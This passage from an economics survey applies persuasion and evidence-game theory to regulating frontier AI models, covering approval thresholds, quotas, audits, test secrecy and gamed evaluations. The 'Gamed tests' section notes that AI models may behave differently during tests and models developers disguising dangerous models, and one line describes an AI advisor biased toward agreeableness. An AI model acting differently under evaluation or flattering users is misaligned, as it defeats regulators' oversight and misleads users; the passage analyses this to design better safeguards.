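A rule can also depend on which test the developer ran. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study such rules in general. The receiver first announces how it will act for every possible test and posterior. The sender sees this rule and commits to one of its available tests. The test produces a result, and the receiver acts as the rule requires.

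If the receiver knows which tests are available and what the sender wants, it can do as well as if it had chosen the test itself. One way is to use a rule economists call "shoot the agent". The receiver responds normally to the available test that is best for it, but after any other test it takes the action the sender likes least. In the running example, the regulator would reject every model unless the developer ran a perfect test. The developer would get 0.6 from that test and 0 from any other, so it would run the perfect test.

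Bergemann and colleagues point out that this works only if the receiver knows which test is the best available and which action would hurt the sender most. An AI regulator can easily identify the most harmful action, because a developer that wants approval dislikes rejection, but it is hard to know which test is the best available. If the regulator demands a perfect test and the best one passes 5% of dangerous models, no developer can comply and the regulator gets 0 instead of 0.42.

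A milder version of the rule requires the regulator to know much less. In the earlier example with three grades of release, the developer avoided a free and conclusive test because an untested model still got limited release. If the regulator commits to rejecting untested models, avoiding the test is worth 0 to the developer, so the developer runs it. The regulator only has to know that the test exists and whether the developer ran it.

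### Deciding case by case

Without any commitment, the regulator takes whichever action is best given its posterior after seeing the evidence. Bergemann and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the receiver then loses the entire value of full information. This happens when the sender can reveal everything or nothing and likes the action the receiver would take without evidence. If the regulator's prior probability of safety were 0.95, for example, it would approve an untested model for an expected payoff of 0.5. Full information would raise that payoff to 0.95, but the developer would reveal nothing because it would be approved anyway.

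At the running example's prior of 0.6, the developer runs K, the test just good enough for approval, and the regulator again gets none of the value of full information.

Bergemann and colleagues divide the receiver's loss into two parts. The *decision loss* comes from not responding to the evidence in the best way, and the *agency loss* comes from the sender choosing a worse test than it could have. Deciding case by case removes the decision loss but can make the agency loss very large. They prove that a receiver that knows neither the sender's bias nor the available tests should use a quota, which removes the agency loss completely, rather than a rule that leaves some of both losses.

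### Quotas

A *quota rule* fixes in advance how often the receiver takes each action, whatever test the sender runs. The regulator might commit to approving 60% of models, starting with those that have the strongest evidence. Under this rule, a more lenient test doesn't get the developer more approvals. If the developer cares even slightly about whether the models it releases are safe, it will choose the test that best separates safe models from dangerous ones.

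With a perfect test, a 60% quota gives the regulator 0.6. If the best test passes 5% of dangerous models, then 62% of models pass and the regulator has to reject a few of those that pass. This leaves it with about 0.41, still much better than the 0 it would get from a threshold of 0.99.

The drawback is that a quota forces the regulator to approve models even when the evidence is poor. If the developer's best test is the lenient test L, the quota lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.49. If the developer has no useful test, the regulator approves 60% of models blindly and loses 1.8.

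The best quota balances these risks. Bergemann and colleagues measure a rule by its worst-case *regret*, the gap between what the receiver gets and what it could have got by knowing the sender's aims and available tests. In the running example, a quota *q* has a regret of 3*q* if there is no useful test, because each blind approval lowers the regulator's payoff by 3 on average. If there is a perfect test, the regret is 0.6 − *q*, because the regulator approves too few safe models. The two are equal at *q* = 0.15, where the regret is 0.45. Deciding case by case has a worst-case regret of 0.6.

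So the rule that minimises worst-case regret is to approve 15% of models, even if nobody has tested them. Few regulators would accept this. Regret treats a missed benefit of 0.45 the same as a loss of 0.45. A regulator that wanted to maximise its worst-case payoff would instead set the quota at zero.

Requiring a minimum test makes the choice of rule much less important. If the law required test B, which never passes a dangerous model, the best quota would be about 50%, with a worst-case regret of about 0.10, compared with 0.12 for deciding case by case.

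The theorem assumes that the sender and receiver partly share aims, in that the sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus a bias that depends only on the action. The bias can be much larger than the shared part. With two states and a yes-or-no decision, the assumption only requires the developer to prefer releasing a safe model to releasing a dangerous one. Any liability for harm, however small, creates that preference. In the earlier analysis, which had no quota, liability had to exceed the developer's gain from release before it improved the choice of test. A quota removes that gain as a competing motive, so a liability of 0.01 would be enough.

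In the running example, the developer doesn't care about safety, so under a quota it is indifferent between all tests, and the result depends on how it breaks the tie. Bergemann and colleagues show that if it picks the test that is worst for the regulator, the best quota is the one that suits the least informative test the developer might have. If that test reveals nothing, the regulator should reject every model.

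The assumption is more demanding when there are more than two states. A developer might worry about accidents that embarrass it but not about misuse that nobody could trace to its model, so it would rank the dangers differently from the regulator. Bergemann and colleagues find that if the sender's aims can depend on the state in any way, a quota is still optimal, but it is again the cautious one based on the least informative test. In their application to AI, the sender is an AI agent advising a user, and its bias is something like a tendency to be agreeable whatever the facts are.

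Quotas suit decisions that come in large numbers, such as university admissions, but a regulator of frontier AI may see only a few models a year. Suppose it gets perfect evidence on five models and has to approve exactly three. Often fewer than three are safe, so it has to approve dangerous ones. On average it loses 0.23 per model, although perfect evidence should be worth 0.6 per model. With 500 models and a quota of 300, it would gain about 0.51 per model.

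The quota in the theorem is a probability that applies to each model separately, so it doesn't require a fixed count, but the regulator then has to use lotteries. Under the 15% quota, a model that a perfect test had shown to be safe would have only a one-in-four chance of approval. That would be hard to defend in public, and with so few models nobody could check whether the regulator was following its rule.

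### When only the developer knows which tests are possible

The 60% quota would be much safer if the regulator could refuse to approve models with weak evidence. *Screening for Choice Sets* derives a similar rule from different assumptions. Its receiver knows what the sender wants and has a prior over which tests the sender can run, but only the sender knows which ones it has. The sender can hide a test but cannot invent one, and once it discloses a test, the receiver can evaluate it fully. The possible sets of tests are nested, so a more capable sender can run every test a less capable one can.

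A capable developer can always pretend to be less capable, so the regulator can't give a developer a lower chance of approval for disclosing more tests. Yet better tests often lead to fewer approvals. In the paper's example, the receiver approves if the posterior is at least one-half, and each test is equally accurate in both states. If the prior probability of the good state is 0.4, a test must be at least 60% accurate to produce any approvals. At 60% accuracy, 48% of cases pass, compared with 40% under a perfect test, so a sender with the perfect test would rather hide it and use the less accurate one.

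Under the best rule, the receiver promises the same approval rate to every sender whose tests are good enough to justify any approvals. The paper calls this a quota with a minimum standard. The receiver approves the cases with the highest posteriors first and stops when it reaches the quota or when no remaining case meets the standard.

Suppose the quota in this example is 44%. A sender whose best test is 65% accurate gets passes in 47% of cases, and the receiver approves most but not all of those passes. A sender with a perfect test would get passes in only 40% of cases, so it adds enough noise to the test to reach 44%. The receiver knows this and accepts it, because with a lower quota it would lose good approvals from less capable senders.

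The rule also works well in the running example, where it has the regulator approve at most 60% of models and never one with a posterior below 0.9. The table compares this rule with the others for three possible limits on testing. It assumes that the developer faces a very small liability, so the developer prefers the better test when two tests would get the same number of approvals.

| Rule | Regulator's payoff if a perfect test exists | If the best test passes 5% of dangerous models | If the best test is L |
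|---|---|---|---|
| Decide case by case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.967 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.99 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject unless the test is perfect | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve exactly 60% | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.49 |
| Approve at most 60%, none below 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |

The last rule is close to the best possible in every column, but this depends on its 60% cap matching the share of models that are safe. If only 30% were safe, the developer could pass all of those plus enough dangerous ones that a third of all models met the standard. That is below the cap, so the regulator's payoff would fall back to 0. If 80% were safe, the cap would block a quarter of the safe models. A regulator that has seen few models may have little idea of the true share.

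*Screening for Choice Sets* also proves that a receiver who commits to the best rule never loses when the sender gains access to more tests. Without commitment, the receiver can lose, as in Ichihashi's example of sound, risky and disastrous models. A regulator that expects evaluation science to improve therefore has another reason to settle its approval rule early. The receiver also never loses when it can run more tests itself, which is an argument for public evaluation laboratories.

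### When the developer already has the evidence

So far, commitment has helped the regulator by changing which test the developer runs. If the tests are already over, the regulator may gain nothing from committing.

In the earlier case, the developer has a conclusive result with probability 0.7 and can hide it. At a threshold of 0.5, where the regulator loses 1 from a wrong approval, it got 0.42 under voluntary disclosure and 0.48 under compulsory disclosure. No approval rule can close that gap. Developers with bad results will come forward only if the regulator promises to approve them at least as often as it approves silent developers. If it approved both groups with probability *s*, it would gain 0.18*s* from safe models and lose 0.40*s* from dangerous ones. It therefore does best by setting *s* to zero and approving neither group, as it would without any commitment.

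*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) proves a general result of this kind. In its example, a dean wants to pay a professor as close as possible to his market value, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows no evidence 50, their average value.

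Committing to a pay scale in advance doesn't help the dean. To get professors with bad evidence to reveal it, he would have to pay them at least as much as professors with no evidence, although they are worth half as much. The best he can do is pay both groups 50.

The result depends on the sender wanting the same thing whatever its evidence. In a variant by Hart and colleagues, half of professors have no evidence and half have bad evidence, and a professor with bad evidence wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45. If he commits to a rule in advance, he could, for example, pay 35 to professors who show bad evidence and 65 to those who show none. Both salaries are equally far from 50, so a professor with bad evidence is willing to reveal it, and the dean can pay each group closer to what it is worth. Similarly,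 a developer that feared liability might not want a full release for a model it knew to be dangerous, and the regulator could then benefit from committing to an approval rule even after testing.

Hart and colleagues also assume that the receiver can choose any point on a scale. A regulator that can only approve or reject is closer to the models of Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, which *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) summarises. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper, the sender makes claims about several features of the state, and the receiver can check one before making a yes-or-no decision. In their 2006 paper, the sender instead presents one piece of the evidence it has. The receiver gains nothing from commitment in either model. In 2011, Itai Sher extended the result for the 2006 model to decisions with more than two options, under a condition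 on how the two sides' payoffs are related. In all three papers, the sender cares only about what the receiver does.

*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) uses aircraft certification to illustrate a technical problem that a yes-or-no decision still causes for the theory. A new design is equally likely to be good or bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of the fault in two-thirds of bad designs. Approving a good design is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one is worth −2, so it approves only if the probability that the design is good is at least 2/3. If manufacturers always disclosed the faults they had evidence of, silence would imply a 3/4 chance that the design was good, and the regulator would approve. But manufacturers would then hide the faults, so in equilibrium the regulator rejects every design.

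Hart and colleagues select among equilibria by assuming that a sender tells the whole truth when it loses nothing by doing so. Jiang shows that no equilibrium of the aircraft example satisfies this condition, so their method makes no prediction. Commitment would still be worthless to the regulator, because approving silent manufacturers with any positive probability would reduce its average payoff. Compulsory disclosure would be worth 1/6 to the regulator.

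Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman published related results in 2019. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, group these results with work that selects the receiver's best equilibrium, which often gives the receiver as much as commitment would. They question whether this selection is always reasonable. In one of their examples, an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers would suit the times, and voters think both equally likely. Voters get 1 from electing the right challenger and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. In the equilibrium that is best for voters, they treat the incumbent's silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, so he can't win by staying silent and reveals what he knows. But he has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is right, so voters have no good reason to read his silence that way.

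Gieczewski and Titova keep only equilibria in which no group of sender types could gain by openly agreeing to send different messages, assuming the receiver correctly understands who has joined. In the politician's case, the only equilibrium left is silence, and voters would gain by committing to vote out a silent incumbent. In the games Hart and colleagues study, however, the best outcome for the receiver meets this condition, which supports the claim that commitment is unnecessary in those games. The proof requires the sender's payoff to change continuously with the receiver's belief, so it doesn't cover a regulator that switches from rejection to approval at a threshold.

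Whether commitment helps a regulator therefore depends mainly on whether it announces its rule early enough to influence which tests the developer runs. A rule announced after testing can only change how the regulator responds to existing evidence. Suppose a developer has run S and its model has passed, giving a posterior of 0.96. If the regulator then raises its threshold to 0.99, it rejects a model whose approval it values at 0.64. The higher threshold could improve tests of the next model, but this model has already been tested.

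AI developers test models throughout development, so a rule published shortly before release may come after they have gathered most of the evidence. For the rule to have its full effect, the regulator would have to publish it before the developer planned its evaluations.

### Whether the regulator would keep its word

Suppose the regulator has announced a threshold of 0.99 and the developer submits evidence that gives a posterior of 0.95. Rejecting the model is worth 0 to the regulator, while approving it is worth 10 × 0.95 − 9 = 0.5. The test is already over, so rejecting the model can't improve it. If the developer expects the regulator to approve anyway, the announcement has no effect and the developer goes back to K.

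The threat can work even if the developer isn't sure the regulator will carry it out. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability *h* that the regulator will insist on 0.99, and that it will otherwise approve at 0.9. K then gives the developer an approval chance of 0.67 × (1 − *h*), compared with 0.61 for the test that reaches 0.99. The stricter test is better for the developer once *h* exceeds one in eleven. A fairly weak threat is enough because the stricter test lowers the chance of approval only slightly. If testing were expensive, or if no test could reach 0.99, the developer would be more willing to gamble on the regulator giving in.

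A threshold is also easier to stick to than a quota. If the developer meets the threshold of 0.99, the regulator approves models at 0.99 and rejects those it knows to be dangerous, which is what it wants to do anyway. A quota regularly requires the regulator to reject models it would like to approve or approve models it would like to reject. The threshold becomes hard to stick to when the regulator has overestimated what tests can do, because it then has to block every model.

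*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists reputation, institutional authority and legislation as sources of commitment for the sender. Its model also lets the receiver commit, and the same sources could bind a regulator. The paper argues that much of the sender's advantage in Bayesian persuasion comes from moving first rather than from being better informed. In the running example, the developer gets 0.67 and the regulator 0 if the developer moves first. If the regulator moves first and demands a perfect test, each gets 0.6. If the two bargained as equals, the standard Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, would also give the perfect test.

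A statute can take the decision away from officials who would be tempted to give in. But it can't just require a posterior of 0.99, because nobody can measure a posterior. It has to name tests and pass marks, even though the tests' error rates are largely unknown. A legislature may also be slow to lower a mark that no developer can reach, or to raise one that has become too easy, and developers can lobby for an exemption.

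An agency can revise its own published standards more quickly as tests improve, but this also makes them less binding. Publishing them still helps if the agency has to explain any departure, especially if a court or a rival developer can challenge the explanation.

A regulator that once approves a model below its threshold may find that developers never take the threshold seriously again. If it approves at a posterior of 0.95, it gains 0.5 now but loses about 0.55 on every later model. Keeping to the threshold is then worthwhile even if it expects only one more model, provided it cares as much about that model as about the present one. At a posterior of 0.98, approving would gain it 0.8, so it would need to expect at least two more models for keeping to the threshold to be worthwhile.

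This reasoning may be too optimistic about real regulators. Officials who refuse a model face criticism now, while the benefit may go to their successors. A government may also see a particular model as vital to its economy or armed forces and make an exception for it. Since frontier models are few and differ greatly, developers might believe that the model really was an exception, in which case the regulator's reputation would survive. Or they might each hope to get the next exception.

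A government could instead appoint a regulator that is more cautious than itself. An official who puts the loss from a wrong approval at 99 rather than 9 has a threshold of 0.99, and actually wants to reject a model with a 0.95 probability of being safe. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a similar argument in 1985 for appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. The appointment binds the government only if it can't easily overrule or replace the official. But this independence also lets the official block every model if the best test turns out to pass 5% of dangerous models, even though the government would get 0.42 from approving those that pass.

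## Adding audits and guarding against gamed tests

A regulator can also check models itself. Suppose it audits a random share *a* of models before deciding on release, and each audit reveals whether the model is safe, whatever the developer reported. The developer's test matters only for unaudited models. The developer's best test is still K, which is worth nothing to the regulator, so the regulator's payoff is 0.6*a*. Auditing one model in ten therefore gives the regulator 0.06, before subtracting the cost of the audits.

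Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, finds the same for a product whose quality varies along a scale. Checks at a fixed rate do not change the seller's best disclosure.

### Auditing in response to a result

Audits are more powerful if the regulator decides whether to run one after seeing the developer's result. At a posterior *p* of 0.9 or more, an audit saves the regulator a loss of 9 with probability 1 − *p*. If an audit costs *c*, the regulator therefore approves without one only if

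9(1 − *p*) ≤ *c*

The developer wants to avoid an audit because the regulator would approve an audited model only if it was safe. If the audit cost *c* is below 0.9, the developer picks a test where a pass gives a posterior probability of safety of 1 − *c*/9. At *c* = 0.09, this probability is 0.99, and the regulator gets a payoff of 0.55 without auditing any models. Random audits would have to cover 91% of models to give the regulator the same payoff.

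The regulator would get the same payoff by committing to a threshold of 0.99, but the threat of an audit is easier to believe. A regulator that had only announced the threshold would be tempted to approve at 0.95. If it could audit at a cost of 0.09, it would rather do that than approve, because an audit at 0.95 saves it 0.45 on average.

*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) studies a receiver that can buy further evidence of any kind, at a cost that depends on how much it learns. The sender's evidence is free, so the sender can supply whatever the receiver would otherwise find out, and in equilibrium the receiver never buys any. With two states and two actions, and under mild conditions, lowering the cost of further evidence never hurts the receiver.

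With more actions, cheaper checking can leave the regulator knowing less. Suppose a regulator can tighten or loosen a safeguard by one or two steps, or leave it alone. If both sides knew the right direction, the regulator would move two steps, but the developer would want only one. The developer therefore reveals just enough for the regulator to move one step. When checking gets cheaper, a regulator that is nearly sure of the direction would check and then move two steps. To prevent this, the developer reveals less, and the regulator still doesn't check. Once checking is cheap enough, the developer can no longer prevent the larger move and reveals everything.

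The regulator might instead have to set its audit rate after seeing which test the developer will run but before seeing the result. Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification*, prove for two states and two actions that the sender then discloses at least as much as it would without audits. In the running example, suppose auditing a share *q* of models costs 0.3*q*². K is worth nothing to the regulator, so the regulator would respond to K by auditing every model. The developer does better with a test that passes only one dangerous model in twelve, because the regulator then audits only half of the models. The regulator's payoff, net of audit costs, is about 0.38.

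Yang's model allows for checks that sometimes fail. In one example, a customer can buy a product for 0.6, and its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without checks, an online platform that wants sales recommends every product with quality above 0.2. The average quality of recommended products is then 0.6, so the customer gains nothing.

If the customer can pay 0.01 for a check that works nine times in ten, the platform recommends only products above 0.34. It tells the customer to buy at once if quality is between 0.50 and 0.92, and it puts the best and worst recommended products into a single group, which the customer checks. A check is worth little when the customer knows quality is close to the price, so the platform uses its most precise information there. A developer that followed the same strategy would give detailed evidence about borderline models and leave the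 regulator to audit a mixture of very good and bad ones.

Yang proves that the sender discloses more when the receiver chooses whether to check than when checks happen at a fixed rate. If checks always work, cheaper checks lead to more disclosure and a higher payoff for the receiver.

### When cheaper audits backfire

These results assume that evidence costs the sender nothing. Suppose instead that, in the running example, any test costs the developer 0.05. If the regulator will audit an untested model, the developer can skip the test and still win approval whenever its model is safe, which is 60% of the time. Testing would raise its chance of approval only slightly.

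| Cost of an audit | Regulator's payoff if tests are free | Regulator's payoff if a test costs the developer 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

When the cost of an audit falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the regulator's payoff drops from 0.14 to 0.05. Auditing an untested model is worth 0.6 to the regulator before subtracting the cost. At a cost of 0.70, the regulator won't audit an untested model, so the developer has to test to have any chance of approval. At 0.55 the regulator will, so the developer skips the test and relies on the audit. The regulator could avoid this loss by committing never to audit an untested model. Without that commitment, the cost has to fall to about 0.46 before the regulator is as well off as it was at 0.70.

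The regulator in this example pays more but still learns the truth. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) show that cheaper checking can also leave receivers knowing less. In their model, a sender wants as many receivers as possible to accept. It publishes evidence at a cost proportional to the variance of the posteriors the evidence produces. After seeing the evidence, each receiver can pay to learn the truth. The cost of checking varies between receivers, and each knows only its own.

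Their formulas give the following figures when the prior is 0.2, the acceptance threshold is 0.5 and either kind of wrong decision causes a loss of 1. The sender gets the average share of receivers that accept, minus 2.5 times the variance.

| | Expensive checks | Cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a check | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Posteriors from the public evidence | 0 and 0.5 | 0.2 only (no evidence) |
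| Receivers that check | 24% | 40% |
| Receivers that end up certain | 84% | 40% |
| Receivers' average loss, including checks | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sender's payoff | 0.13 | 0.08 |

When checks are expensive, 70% of receivers on average accept after good public news. When checks are cheap, every receiver that hears good news checks it, and the share falls to 50%. The sender then does better by publishing nothing and relying on the receivers that find good news themselves. More receivers check, but they no longer have the public evidence, which had ruled out the good state 60% of the time. Their final information is a garbling of what they had before.

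Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that such a region exists for every prior below one half. The result holds when every receiver's threshold is close to one half, and it averages over the possible costs of checking. An earlier version, *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, presented lower disclosure as its main finding, but the October 2026 revision limits that finding to certain ranges of costs. In other ranges, cheaper checks make the sender disclose more.

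Lukyanov and Safaryan attribute the contrast with Matysková and Montes to two of their own assumptions: the sender pays for public evidence, and receivers must learn either everything or nothing. The sender's cost seems to matter more. When all receivers have a threshold of one half, cheaper checks never reduce disclosure if the multiplier on the variance is below 2 instead of 2.5. Yang's model also has all-or-nothing checks, but disclosure is free. Lukyanov and Safaryan report that in the 2026 journal version of Yang's paper, cheaper checks never make a correct decision less likely when quality is uniformly distributed.

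AI evaluations are expensive, so developers might do less testing of their own if a government subsidised audits. A minimum test would limit this effect. But the proof that receivers end up less informed doesn't cover a single regulator with a threshold of 0.9. It more closely fits a group of customers who are each deciding whether to adopt a model.

Receivers could also share what they find, which gives each less reason to check. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that two receivers can then learn less in total but both be better off on average, because they do less checking. In the cases where Lukyanov and Safaryan prove this for full sharing, the chance of learning the truth falls by less than half a percentage point, so the loss is a weak reason for agencies to keep audit results from one another.

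### Gamed tests

The analysis so far assumes that a test's error rates are the same in practice as on paper, but a developer that games the test changes them. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives the example of car makers that fitted "defeat devices", which reduced emissions only under test conditions. AI models may also behave differently during tests.

Suppose developers can make one dangerous model in five look exactly like a safe one to the stricter test, S. The disguised models pass 90% of the time, so the overall pass rate for dangerous models is

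0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22

instead of 0.05. A pass now gives a posterior of 0.86, which is too low for approval. A regulator that doesn't know about the gaming would approve anyway and get −0.25. Even for a regulator that does know, S becomes worthless once developers can disguise about 12% of dangerous models.

The gamed version of S is a garbling of S, but gaming and garbling are different operations. Garbling changes a test's results, while gaming changes what goes into the test. In the notation used earlier for Blackwell's theorem, garbling turns a test P into PM, and gaming turns it into FP, where F gives the probability that a model in one state looks to the test like a model in another. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that with more than two states, the gamed test isn't necessarily less informative. If developers disguise barely safe models as very safe ones but don't disguise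 dangerous ones, the test may separate safe models from dangerous ones better than before.

They work out the best test for a regulator that knows what gaming costs. In the two-state case, suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous and can disguise it at a cost of 0.5, half the value of approval. If the test passed every safe model, the developer would gain by disguising its model. The regulator can remove this incentive by passing a random half of the safe models and no undisguised dangerous ones, which gives it a payoff of 0.3. If disguise costs *d*, between 0 and 1, the regulator's payoff is 0.6*d*, so raising the cost of disguise helps it as much as an equal increase in the rate of random audits.

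Perez-Richet and Skreta's main model has a continuous scale. Suppose an AI model's safety margin runs from −1 to 1 and the regulator wants to approve every model above 0. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and faking costs it 2 per unit of margin. The regulator sets the pass mark at 0.5. A developer whose model has a margin of 0.2 will spend 0.6 to make it look like 0.5. Faking a pass for a model below 0 would cost more than 1, so its developer doesn't try. All the acceptable models pass and no others do, even though many developers cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification* and show that the best test has to induce it.

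If faking costs only 0.8 per unit, the developer of a model just below 0 gains 0.2 by faking its result, even when the pass mark is 1. The best test then approves such a model with probability 0.2 if the developer doesn't fake its result. If faking costs less than that, the test must also reject some models that reach the mark.

Such a test would be hard to defend for catastrophic risks, because it is designed to pass some models that fall short. It also makes the developers of acceptable models spend money on cheating. The regulator has to know what cheating costs, which may be harder to estimate than the test's error rates.

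The regulator does better if it can detect gaming. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a regulator that can see how much a developer has gamed a test and discount the result accordingly. In the two-state case, the best test has a continuous range of signals, and more gaming makes more of them too weak to justify approval. According to the abstract of an earlier version, by Perez and Skreta, the best test has at least half the value of full information, which would be 0.3 in the running example. If gaming costs nothing and the regulator can't detect it, no test is useful.

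Watching a developer more closely can also make gaming the test more attractive. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models a principal that keeps an agent on probation and chooses how intensively to test it. A bad agent can imitate a good one, at an ongoing cost. Suppose imitation costs 1 a month and passing is worth 10 more to the bad agent than staying on probation. If an imitator had more than a 10% chance of passing each month, the bad agent would imitate and the test would reveal nothing. The principal therefore has to test less intensively and take longer to learn which type of agent it has.

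Staged release may have this problem, because a developer might take special care during the trial and relax afterwards. But the principal in Cetemen and Dilmé's model gains nothing from good behaviour on probation, whereas the public would benefit if a developer kept a dangerous AI model under control during a trial.

### Keeping the test secret

Developers can prepare for a test more easily if they know what is in it. Bank supervisors have the same problem with stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) ask whether supervisors should reveal the models behind their estimates. As of 2020, the US Federal Reserve published some equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but kept part of the models secret.

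In Leitner and Williams's analysis, a bank knows how a risky investment would do in a crisis, while the supervisor has only a rough estimate. The bank fails the test if it makes the investment and the estimate is below a pass mark. If the supervisor reveals the estimate first, the bank makes any investment that will let it pass, including ones it knows to be bad. If the supervisor keeps the estimate secret, the bank avoids bad investments for fear of failing, but it may avoid some good ones too.

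Secrecy can make a poor test useful. Suppose the developer in the running example knows whether its model is safe, and a failed test costs it 0.5. The regulator uses the lenient test L, which passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If the developer can find out the result beforehand, it submits every model that will pass, and L is worth nothing, as before. If it can't, submitting a dangerous model gives it an expected payoff of

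0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05

so it submits only safe ones. The regulator approves 90% of these and gets 0.54. For this to work, it has to commit to rejecting the other 10%, although it can infer that they are safe too.

Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the supervisor can set the pass mark freely, because the supervisor can then make the test easy enough for good investments to go ahead. Partial disclosure is sometimes better still. For example, the supervisor can announce only whether its estimate is above or below a certain level, and a bank will invest more cautiously if it hears that the estimate is low.

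The ranking reverses if the supervisor must apply one pass mark to very different banks. A developer that lost only 0.2 from failing L would submit dangerous models, while one that lost 10 wouldn't submit even safe ones. AI developers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies, so this exception could matter. Secrecy also has a drawback outside the model, since independent experts can't look for mistakes in a test they haven't seen.

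Under the licences Singh and colleagues propose, companies with non-compliant models also choose not to apply. The regulator therefore learns something from a company's decision to apply that the company never had to report. This is an inference from their result, which is about market entry, not disclosure.

A company can also game the tests by switching between failing models, which Singh and colleagues' condition on the rules excludes. Suppose a rule requires an average score of 90 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 100 and 85, and another scores 85 and 100, so each fails one test. A company that switched between them at random, with equal odds, would average 92.5 on both and pass. Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator could treat every such mixture as non-compliant. That closes the loophole, but it also keeps out some compliant companies, because a single model that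 scores 92.5 on both tests produces the same averages.

### The auditor as intermediary

An auditor can also stand between the developer and the regulator and pass on only part of what a test finds. By Blackwell's theorem, this filtering can't make any given test more informative, but it can lead the developer to choose a better test. Andrew Kosenko's work on mediated persuasion shows that a receiver can gain from a mediator that can only garble the sender's results.

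Suppose the auditor issues a certificate when the posterior is at least 0.99 and otherwise reports only that it has not certified the model. A developer whose test could raise the posterior to at most 0.95 would never get a certificate, so the regulator would stay at its prior of 0.6 and reject the model. The developer therefore chooses a test that reaches 0.99, and the regulator gets 0.55. A regulator that saw the full results would be tempted to approve at 0.95, but this one learns only whether the model was certified. The auditor's filter thus replaces the regulator's commitment to a strict threshold, provided that the auditor sticks to its own rule and the developer can't send the full results directly to the regulator. As with any strict threshold, the regulator gets nothing if no available test can reach 0.99.

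The auditor also needs a reason to do the work well. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), a principal hires a mediator to influence a receiver. The mediator privately chooses a test and bears its cost, and the principal can base the mediator's pay only on what the receiver does. If a developer hired an auditor on these terms and paid a flat fee, the auditor would save money by producing no evidence. If the developer paid only when the regulator approved the model, the auditor would want approval as much as the developer does. If tests were also free, the auditor would choose K, and the regulator would again get nothing.

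## Using several developers and outside evaluators

A regulator usually deals with several developers, and outside evaluators may test their models too. Whether more sources give the regulator more information depends on which models each party can test and whether the regulator can check what it is told.

### Two drug companies

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) starts with an example in which competition suppresses evidence. Two companies each sell a drug, and each drug has a 0.2 chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company wants to sell to as many consumers as possible, and can either let consumers find out whether its own drug works for them or stay silent.

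The table gives the share of consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both companies stay silent, they split the consumers who always buy, and the cautious ones buy nothing. If only company 1 reveals, it sells to the one in five consumers its drug works for, including the cautious ones. The other 80% of those who always buy go to company 2, which sells to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of all consumers. If both reveal, 36% of cautious consumers find a drug that works for them, and total sales rise from 0.50 to 0.68.

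Silence is better for company 1 whatever company 2 does, since 0.25 is more than 0.20 and 0.40 is more than 0.34. The same is true for company 2, so both stay silent and consumers learn nothing. If the companies had coordinated to maximise their total sales, both would have revealed.

Now suppose each company can also test the other's drug. If both are silent, company 1 can raise its share from 0.25 to 0.40 by revealing how well company 2's drug works. Company 2 has the same incentive, and consumers end up fully informed about both drugs.

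### When competition cannot reduce information

Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever tests the others choose, each party can choose a test that produces any outcome that is more informative than the others' tests alone and that all the parties could produce together. An outcome is the distribution of posteriors that results from all the evidence combined. The original drug example fails this condition because company 1 can't produce the outcome in which consumers learn only about company 2's drug.

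Their main theorem compares equilibrium outcomes with the parties' joint choice, the outcome that maximizes the parties' total payoff. The joint choice is never more informative than an equilibrium outcome, whatever the parties' preferences, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected.

To see why, suppose the joint choice were more informative than some equilibrium. The joint choice has a higher total payoff, so at least one party must prefer it. In a Blackwell-connected setting, that party could produce the joint choice by changing only its own test, so the original outcome was not an equilibrium. If the setting is not Blackwell-connected, some party cannot reach some more informative outcome alone. If that party wants the outcome and everyone else is indifferent, they would choose it jointly, but in equilibrium the others may have no reason to help.

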